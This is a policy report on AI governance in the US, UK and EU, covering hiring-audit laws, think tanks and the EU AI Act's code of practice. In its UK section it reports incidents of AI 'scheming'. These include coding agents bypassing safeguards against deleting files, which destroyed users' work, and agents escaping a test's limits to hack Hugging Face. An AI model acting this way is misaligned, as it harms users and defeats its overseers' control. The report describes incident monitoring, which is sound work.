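Public deliberation gives ordinary people time to learn about a subject before they give an opinion. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 people for about 60 hours of discussion on facial recognition and similar technologies. The participants asked for stronger laws and an independent body to oversee the technologies. Deliberation is more informative than a quick poll about an unfamiliar technology, but 50 people are a small sample, and the organizers choose which experts the participants hear.

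AI Now also argues that a few companies control the chips, data and cloud services that everyone else needs, so rules for individual products don't address the main problem. GovAI's researchers see the small number of chip suppliers as a convenient place to regulate, while AI Now considers such concentration itself a reason for antitrust action. AI Now's work on labor follows from its analysis of market power, because a company with few competitors can more easily impose automated monitoring and scheduling on its workers.

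### New York City's hiring audits

The best test of mandatory audits so far is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among applicants must hire an independent auditor to audit the tools every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

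Data & Society commented on the draft rules in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, and later worked with Cornell University and Consumer Reports to check whether employers were complying. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, there were only 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

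These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its tool and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

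Some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others doing the same. This protects applicants from biased software, but they can still face a biased recruiter, whose decisions nobody has to audit.

Others had a reason to keep bad results private. A low ratio could help an applicant sue, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. The difference is consistent with selective publication, though it could have other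 causes.

### What later reviews found

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and tools that seemed to pass could have failed if those people had been counted. Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether a tool was improving.

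New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 help line, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. The researchers had therefore done much of the work of finding companies for the city to review, but because their lists contained only companies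 with published audits, the department's review missed every company that had not published one.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head had already told the City Council that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources. She also said there had been few complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them and the help line misdirected most of the test calls. After the review, the department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but it declined to investigate why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

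The department has since become more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under Khan, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools, among other precautions. But better enforcement can't fully make up for a definition that lets employers decide whether the law covers them. A future law could instead cover every tool that scores applicants, however much weight the employer gives the score, and require employers to file their audits in a public register.

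### Does talk of extinction divert lawmakers?

Many researchers who study these harms think that warnings about human extinction make it harder to pass and enforce laws like New York's. The argument became prominent when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described a donor-funded network of AI staff in Congress and federal agencies. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy and copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress gives a technology its attention once and then moves on, so it has to decide what to do with that one chance.

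Raji also objected to a proposal to require a license to develop advanced AI, arguing that only the largest companies could easily get one. Adam Thierer makes the same argument, but he wants less regulation, while Raji wants rules for the systems already in use. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most and leave smaller ones alone.

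RAND's spokesman told Politico that analysts could discuss catastrophes and other effects of AI at the same time. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, similarly asks why people shouldn't care about both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely, which would mean that work on those harms also helps prevent extinction. For example, a country where AI-generated falsehoods had destroyed trust in officials would cope worse with a pandemic.

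Both sides favor independent audits and want companies to disclose more, and the FRONTIER Act would require audits of the largest developers. But an auditor who compares hiring rates learns nothing about biological weapons, so someone still has to decide what audits must cover. In *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro of Data & Society point out that most AI companies' safety frameworks require action on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not on racial discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions.

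### Evidence on the trade-off

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about AI catastrophes make people less concerned about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read these headlines, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which remained greater than their concern about catastrophe.

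In the second experiment, however, people who read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The study is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. But it can't settle Venkatasubramanian's point, because a voter can worry about two issues at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

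Laws offer more direct evidence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They find the distraction argument largely unsupported, though they concede that there may be some trade-offs. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Still, later events mostly fit their conclusion, although nobody knows what Congress would have done if it had heard less about extinction. In 2025 California passed both a safety law for frontier models and a law on companion chatbots, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. The licensing proposal that worried Raji never became law.

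Research has changed more. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share on ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. Because the conferences nearly tripled in size, the number of ethics papers at least doubled, although it might have grown more if safety had attracted fewer researchers.

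They also found that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the title or abstract. This is partly because their method put each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics. But other studies also find little contact between safety and ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that more than 80% of collaborations were within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the dispute, and only 32 as openly hostile to the other side. Much of this separation is probably ordinary specialization, since a paper on hiring software has little reason to discuss rogue AI. Even so, each field may miss useful work by the other, because both study transparency and weak governance.

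The critics' case against AI safety groups is most plausible on funding, but the evidence is also weakest there. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* surveyed civil society groups worldwide and found that only 17% tried to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI, and many lacked funds and expertise. An Indian researcher told CIVICUS that funders would pay for an AI safety institute but not for work on whether police should use AI at all. That is one person's experience, and it doesn't show that safety groups took money that critics would otherwise have received.

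### Since 2025

The rights-focused institutes lost much of their influence in Washington when Trump returned to office. His AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risks. States and cities became more important to these groups, which is one reason they opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws. They have had setbacks in the states too. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI discrimination law with a weaker one.

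These institutes have had more success with subjects that also worry conservatives. AI Now published a guide for state and local officials who want to stop or limit data center construction, and Data & Society studies how the centers affect nearby communities. People who have never thought about algorithmic bias may care a lot about their electricity bills and water supply. Even Trump's order against state AI laws left room for rules on data centers and child safety.

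In early 2025, AI Now and several other groups also proposed banning companies from using personal data to set each customer's price. New York's City Council has since passed a ban on personalized pricing, according to WilmerHale. The city's consumer protection department backed the ban, so it is hard to tell how much the groups' proposal contributed.

The rights groups and their new allies have found it harder to agree on children's use of chatbots. In an October 2025 report, CDT found that nearly one in five American high school students said they or someone they knew had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. The wording of the question makes such relationships look more common than they are, because many students may have had the same classmate in mind, but the finding drew attention to a use of chatbots that few schools had planned for. Some child-safety campaigners want companies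 to check every user's age. CDT has long objected that adults would then have to hand over identity documents or face scans to use ordinary services, and that teenagers could lose access to information they need.

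## Which organizations inform AI policy in the United Kingdom?

In Britain, an organization that convinces a few ministers and their advisers can turn its ideas into policy without a fight like the one over the American moratorium. The government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so most bills that ministers want become law, and much of British AI policy has not needed a bill. Ministers rely on small teams of political advisers. Civil servants change jobs often, so a department may have few people who know a technical subject well, and it borrows others on temporary secondments. GovAI, for example, has lent staff to the technology ministry.

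The same outsiders can therefore turn up repeatedly. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, testified in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) as Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak's representative for that year's AI Safety Summit. After Labour won the 2024 election, Clifford wrote its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Tom Westgarth, who joined the small team working on the plan inside the ministry, was on the Tony Blair Institute's payroll.

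This kind of influence can also disappear quickly, because advice that depends on knowing a particular minister loses much of its value when that minister leaves. Britain has had three prime ministers since the 2023 summit.

### The AI Security Institute

The government also has its own experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Sunak's government founded as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and Labour renamed in 2025. Like CAISI, its government counterpart in the United States, AISI tests frontier models. It also funds outside research.

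AISI cannot compel companies to do anything. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that it depends on voluntary cooperation. A company can refuse to show AISI a model before release, keep an incident secret, or release a model that AISI thinks is dangerous.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent think tank in Whitehall, London's government district. Its founders thought governments neglect long-term dangers because ministers are always dealing with immediate crises. It works on "extreme risks", mainly from AI and biotechnology, but not on nuclear weapons or climate change. It says it takes some of its ideas from effective altruism, chiefly the focus on important problems that few people work on.

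CLTR aims to help officials as well as persuade them. It offers government "extra hands", and its EA Forum profile lists placing experts in government among its activities. Open Philanthropy gave it £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million from other donors.

Its best-known proposal on AI is a system for reporting incidents. Airlines and hospitals report accidents and near misses so that investigators can find the cause and warn everyone else. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, according to Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, but Britain had no comparable system for AI. Existing regulators would each hear about some failures in their own industry, but nobody would have an overall picture of failures in general-purpose models, misuse by criminals or harm from AI companions.

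CLTR published the paper shortly before the 2024 election and kept its requests modest. It asked the government to start by reporting failures of its own AI systems in public services, then ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and build a small team that could investigate incidents and perhaps run a trial database. By September 2025 CLTR wanted more. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes a report in which CLTR called for emergency powers, a legal duty to report serious incidents and a national AI security strategy.

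CLTR itself also began collecting incidents of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal that its developer or user doesn't want. Laboratory tests for scheming can be criticised because researchers set up the situation, so Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for cases from ordinary use. They searched the social network X for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They then screened the posts, scored the evidence in each out of nine, kept those with at least five points and merged duplicates. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work.

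The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people were also giving agents much more work, and the study can't show whether each agent misbehaved more often. The total of 698 includes "scheming-related" behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction, so not every incident involved deception. Screenshots can also be faked. The method is better for showing that a behavior happens outside the laboratory than for measuring how common it is.

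The government has adopted the monitoring more readily than the legal duties. AISI now funds CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Also in July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a letter, UK Parliament asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. In November the business committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop a model's deployment.

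### The Tony Blair Institute

Former Labour prime minister Tony Blair's institute (TBI) is far larger than any other British think tank. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reports that it had more than 900 staff in at least 45 countries and a turnover of $145.3 million in 2023. By comparison, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a well-established rival, had an income of £4.3 million in 2023–24. TBI is also a different kind of organization, because many of its staff advise foreign governments and help them carry out policies.

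TBI argues that Britain can't afford good public services unless the state uses AI quickly and widely. Blair told Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, that there was "no other route to growth". Since AI needs data, TBI wants the government to link records that different agencies hold. In May 2024 it proposed a single point of access to National Health Service (NHS) data, which an organization outside the NHS would host under government control.

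Labour came to power two months later. The health department soon asked TBI's health policy director, Charlotte Refsum, to help design a public consultation on patient data, then appointed her to a working group for its ten-year NHS plan. The finished plan included both of TBI's ideas. In May 2025, Kyle told officials to work with TBI on a proposed National Data Library and sent them TBI's early work on it.

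### Larry Ellison's money

Larry Ellison, the founder of the American software company Oracle, funded much of TBI's growth. Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) traced $130 million that he gave between 2021 and 2023 and another $218 million in later pledges, mostly through his foundation. TBI had about 200 staff before his donations. Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, and it sells the kind of database a government would need to link its records.

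The journalists spent four months interviewing 29 current and former TBI employees and obtained government documents under freedom of information law. Former staff described joint retreats with Oracle and pressure to promote its products abroad. Two recalled that sections on risks began to disappear from their draft reports. One said that TBI and Oracle were "inseparable" on technology policy. In February 2025, Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that NHS data was too "fragmented". Two weeks later, TBI published a paper that used the same word about Britain's data.

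TBI replied that it is separate from Oracle, that it doesn't promote the commercial interests of Oracle or any other supplier, and that governments alone choose what to buy. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said that donations are ringfenced and there is no conflict of interest. The journalists did not suggest that anyone broke the law.

Official documents provide strong evidence of TBI's access to government, but the evidence that Ellison's money changed the institute's advice is weaker. Most of the former employees were anonymous, and Blair was enthusiastic about technology long before Ellison's large donations. TBI had also proposed joining up NHS data months before the conversation in Dubai, and many medical researchers with no connection to Oracle want the same thing. The medical charity Wellcome will host the new health data service.

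TBI's comments on particular products are harder to defend. In an August 2024 paper, it found "good reasons" to build new health records on an existing system run by Oracle, and called using a system from Oracle's competitor Palantir "a controversial option". Readers can't easily tell whether TBI's researchers reached that view honestly, and the institute could have avoided the problem by leaving the choice of supplier out of its papers.

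### How much time could AI save?

In July 2024, days after the election, TBI published *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, which estimated that AI could help with more than 40% of public-sector workers' tasks and save about a fifth of their time. This gave ministers a large figure to cite when arguing for spending on AI.

The researchers started from O*NET, an American government database that divides occupations into nearly 20,000 tasks. Asking experts about every task would have taken too long, so the researchers used GPT-4, which had recently been OpenAI's leading language model, to estimate whether AI could help with each task and how much time it might save. They then combined these estimates for whole jobs. For example, if an administrator spends a tenth of the week drafting letters and GPT-4 estimates that AI could halve that time, the task adds 5% of the week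 to the estimated saving for the job.

The website 404 Media reported the method under a headline about asking ChatGPT, and the linguist Emily Bender compared it to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The comparison is too harsh, because OpenAI researchers found in 2023 that GPT-4's ratings of tasks often agreed with those of human raters. But the human raters were guessing too, so the agreement doesn't show that either was right.

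A bigger problem is that asking GPT-4 about thousands of tasks doesn't make the total reliable. Random mistakes would largely cancel out, but if GPT-4 was generally too optimistic about AI, adding more tasks wouldn't remove the error. The task descriptions also come from American jobs, and a short description may leave out why a task takes so long, such as waiting for another department to reply.

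Later trials came closer to measuring actual use. The Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a working day, well below TBI's estimate, and people may overestimate how much time a tool saves them. The business department also tested Copilot and found no firm evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. These results don't refute TBI's estimate, which covered what many kinds of AI could do after years of investment. AI has also improved so much since 2024 that GPT-4's estimates for some tasks may have been too low. The study is a rough guess at what is technically possible, and a finance ministry would be taking a large risk if it treated the study as a forecast of savings.

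### The Alan Turing Institute, the Institute for Government and IPPR

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and does much more scientific research than a think tank. Its policy work includes the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which studies technology and national security. CETaS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) wrote *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers. The institute depends heavily on public money. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told it to concentrate on defense and security and warned that the government might review its funding, so its independence has limits that a privately funded institute doesn't face.

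The Institute for Government studies how ministers and civil servants work in every policy area. It is more likely to ask whether a department has the people to carry out an AI policy than whether a model is dangerous. In its podcast *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, its staff discussed how a prime minister can prepare for the next AI shock.

IPPR is a center-left think tank that mostly studies how AI will affect work and the economy. Its journal published *A modern Britain* (Jones, 2026), a lecture in which the Labour politician Darren Jones named AI, climate change and defense as the three main forces shaping Britain's next decade. Labour has long relied on taxing economic growth to pay for public services, and Jones asked what will happen to that approach.

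### An AI bill or international principles first?

Britain still has no general AI law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for one, along with a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee had heard about software that flags workers for discipline without good reason and about police scanning faces in public. It also objected that large developers can pass legal liability on to the smaller organizations that use their systems. The committee's concerns were close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's. The business committee's report two months later focused mainly on frontier models and matched more of CLTR's proposals.

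In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers had not agreed on how far AI rules should go or which risks they should cover. On November 20, the government responded to the human rights committee by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

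Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, when Britain will hold the group's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and quick reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Incident reporting, which the think tank CLTR and many others had asked for, is now on the prime minister's agenda, though as a principle for other countries to accept and not yet as a duty on companies.

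The most direct influence on Burnham seems to have come from inside government and from the AI companies. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister attributed his intervention to AISI, the heads of AI laboratories and other leaders. AISI had written to him the day before that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said the four principles echoed many in the committee's report.

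There is a good argument for starting abroad, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and a British law could do little about a model that a company trains and uses entirely in another country. But Britain could set conditions for companies that sell there, as the European Union does. Waiting for the G20 also leaves AISI dependent on developers' goodwill for at least another year. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before the summit.

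In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), the foreign-policy think tank Chatham House supported using the G20 presidency but warned that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Winning that support will be difficult. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Trump told a United Nations meeting in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the same meeting.

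## What part did research organizations play in the EU AI Act and its code of practice?

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a general AI law, and research organizations had years to influence it before it passed in 2024. Their influence is clearest in the rules for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no such rules, but the final Act has a chapter of them. Academics and think-tank researchers led the writing of the code of practice, which sets out how companies can comply with these rules.

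### Where outsiders can get in

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the proposal, then settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues.

In 2018, before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to draw up ethics guidelines for AI. They included Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Another member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained afterwards that industry had dominated the group and that the group had weakened a list of AI uses Europe should never allow.

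Anyone can respond to the Commission's public consultations. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) compared the responses on AI and found that every type of organization supported some regulation. Businesses worried less about AI's dangers than other organizations and wanted looser rules, especially in countries with strong AI industries.

The Commission also pays for research, including a study of compliance costs that CEPS worked on and that accompanied the 2021 draft. The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the American think tank ITIF, used the study's figures to estimate that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the estimate was far too high, partly because the expensive requirements applied to only a minority of AI systems.

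The Commission has its own scientists at the Joint Research Centre for technical questions. Since the Act passed, the center has gathered outside opinions, including some from GovAI staff, on which models the rules should cover. The answers help determine which companies have to comply.

In Parliament, outsiders mostly try to reach the rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill. For the AI Act these were Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Rapporteurs and their advisers have to draft many amendments, so a think tank that offers usable wording can save them time. Trilogues are harder to influence because the papers are confidential, and outsiders depend on contacts and leaks.

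### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for choosing job applicants was high-risk, for example, and a spam filter was not. A language model didn't fit because it has no single purpose. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's work, suggested a new Article 52a. It would have excluded general-purpose systems from the Act unless someone used them in a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

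The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) responded to the Slovenian text by recommending a definition of general purpose AI systems and wording for three articles about them. The argument for including these systems in the Act was that a small company building a hiring tool on somebody else's model can't inspect the training data or repair the model, so it shouldn't carry all the legal duties. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a similar criticism by the law professor Lilian Edwards, who argued that the draft treated AI like a finished product with one manufacturer.

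The term was hard to define. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms* describes a roundtable at which people from companies, nonprofits and government agencies mostly agreed that the proposed definition was too broad and vague. They feared it could hold back developers while protecting people poorly.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, days before the Council agreed on a position that included general-purpose AI. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. Parliament adopted stronger rules in June 2023. ChatGPT probably persuaded more politicians than any policy paper, but the institutes had raised the problem before ChatGPT's release and had wording ready when politicians wanted it.

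Google and Microsoft resisted, wanting the duties to fall on businesses that put a general-purpose system to a risky use. OpenAI told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. General-purpose models were still an open political issue when the final trilogue began in December (Council of the EU, 2023).

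The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance in Brussels, proposed in September 2023 that duties should grow with a model's capabilities. The December deal took that form. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*.

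| What research and rights groups wanted | What the Act did |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI (Future of Life Institute) | Included them |
| Heavier duties for more capable models (The Future Society) | Created two tiers |
| Assessment by outsiders (Future of Life Institute) | Let most developers assess themselves |
| Rights for people whom AI affects (Ada Lovelace Institute) | Gave them a right to complain, and to an explanation of some decisions |
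| Checks on fundamental rights before use (digital-rights groups) | Required them of public bodies and some companies |
| A ban on face recognition in public (digital-rights groups) | Restricted live use by police, with exceptions |

A match between a proposal and the law doesn't show that one caused the other. Spain, which chaired the Council's work in late 2023, was also looking for a tiered compromise. The rights groups' demands, which survived in weaker form, are easier to trace because few governments or companies shared them.

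### Writing the code of practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose AI in a few pages. For example, it requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't explain what a good assessment involves. The code of practice provides such details. In July 2024, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, invited people to help write the code. The office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups.

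| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Internal governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Most of the experts came from universities. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was at Stanford, and Ziosi worked at an AI governance program in Oxford. Anderljung came from GovAI, and Privitera ran the KIRA Center, a small think tank in Berlin. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the AI Office on the law while the experts were writing the safety and security chapter. He also testified to Parliament in favor of "law-following AI", his institute's idea.

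The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on July 10, 2025, a little over two months late. By the European Commission's count, more than 1,400 people took part, sending over 1,600 written comments and attending 40 workshops. Because the experts wrote the code, they had much more influence than an ordinary participant.

### What happened to discrimination

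The code's list of systemic risks changed between drafts. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft still required every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess discrimination. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider.

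This suited companies, which had complained that the code was too broad. There was also a reasonable argument for it, because discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The experts' backgrounds may also have mattered, since several who wrote the safety chapter study catastrophic risks. The drafts alone don't show which of these was decisive.

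The change angered CDT's European branch and other rights groups. Benifei, Tudorache and other politicians who had worked on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, to object that a voluntary code was narrowing what legislators had agreed. The final version partly reversed the change. It requires companies to assess four named risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation) and to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company judges whether those other risks are systemic. Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the result, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

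Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, also resembles earlier think-tank research. It separates four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and checking that the arrangement works. In 2022 Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed that AI companies adopt a similar division of labor from banking, and his colleague Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on internal governance. But the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) points out that many safety-critical industries already work this way, so the experts could have found the idea without Schuett.

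OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the law. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its work matched the code. OpenAI had a safety framework years earlier, so this is weak evidence that the code changed its behavior, though the code does make such a framework harder to abandon.

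### Complaints about access

Civil society groups objected that AI companies had their own workshops with the chairs, besides the meetings open to everyone. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued that this gave developers a structural advantage. The AI Office had announced the workshops from the start, reasoning that developers would have to follow the code. It also promised in its call for participants to share minutes with everyone, though these would let others see a company's arguments only after it had made them in person.

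Short deadlines added to the problem. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the second came out just before Christmas with comments due on January 15. A large company can assign lawyers to review a draft that quickly, while a rights group may have one person covering the whole Act.

Companies complained that the code added duties not in the Act. The Commission replied that the code is guidance and creates no obligations. This is legally correct, but a company may feel little freedom to ignore guidance that the regulator uses to judge compliance.

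The dispute over access continued with the Act's permanent advisory bodies. In April 2026 a coalition coordinated by European Digital Rights, a Brussels network, protested in a letter that the Commission had still not set up the Advisory Forum, which is supposed to include civil society. The letter had the backing of 35 organizations and researchers, according to CADE's *Civil society urges EU AI Office to establish Advisory Forum*. The Commission appointed the forum on June 1. Only 36 of its 174 members represent registered nonprofits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*. Academics hold some of the other seats. In November the members chose Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs.

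Researchers on AI safety are better represented on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. Four of the code's 13 authors belong to it: Anderljung, Bengio, Castets-Renard and Samwald. Its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has run The Future Society. Members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Members can't work for a model developer during their term, and they must publish their interests. These rules limit financial conflicts of interest, but the panel can still judge companies by a code that some of its members wrote.

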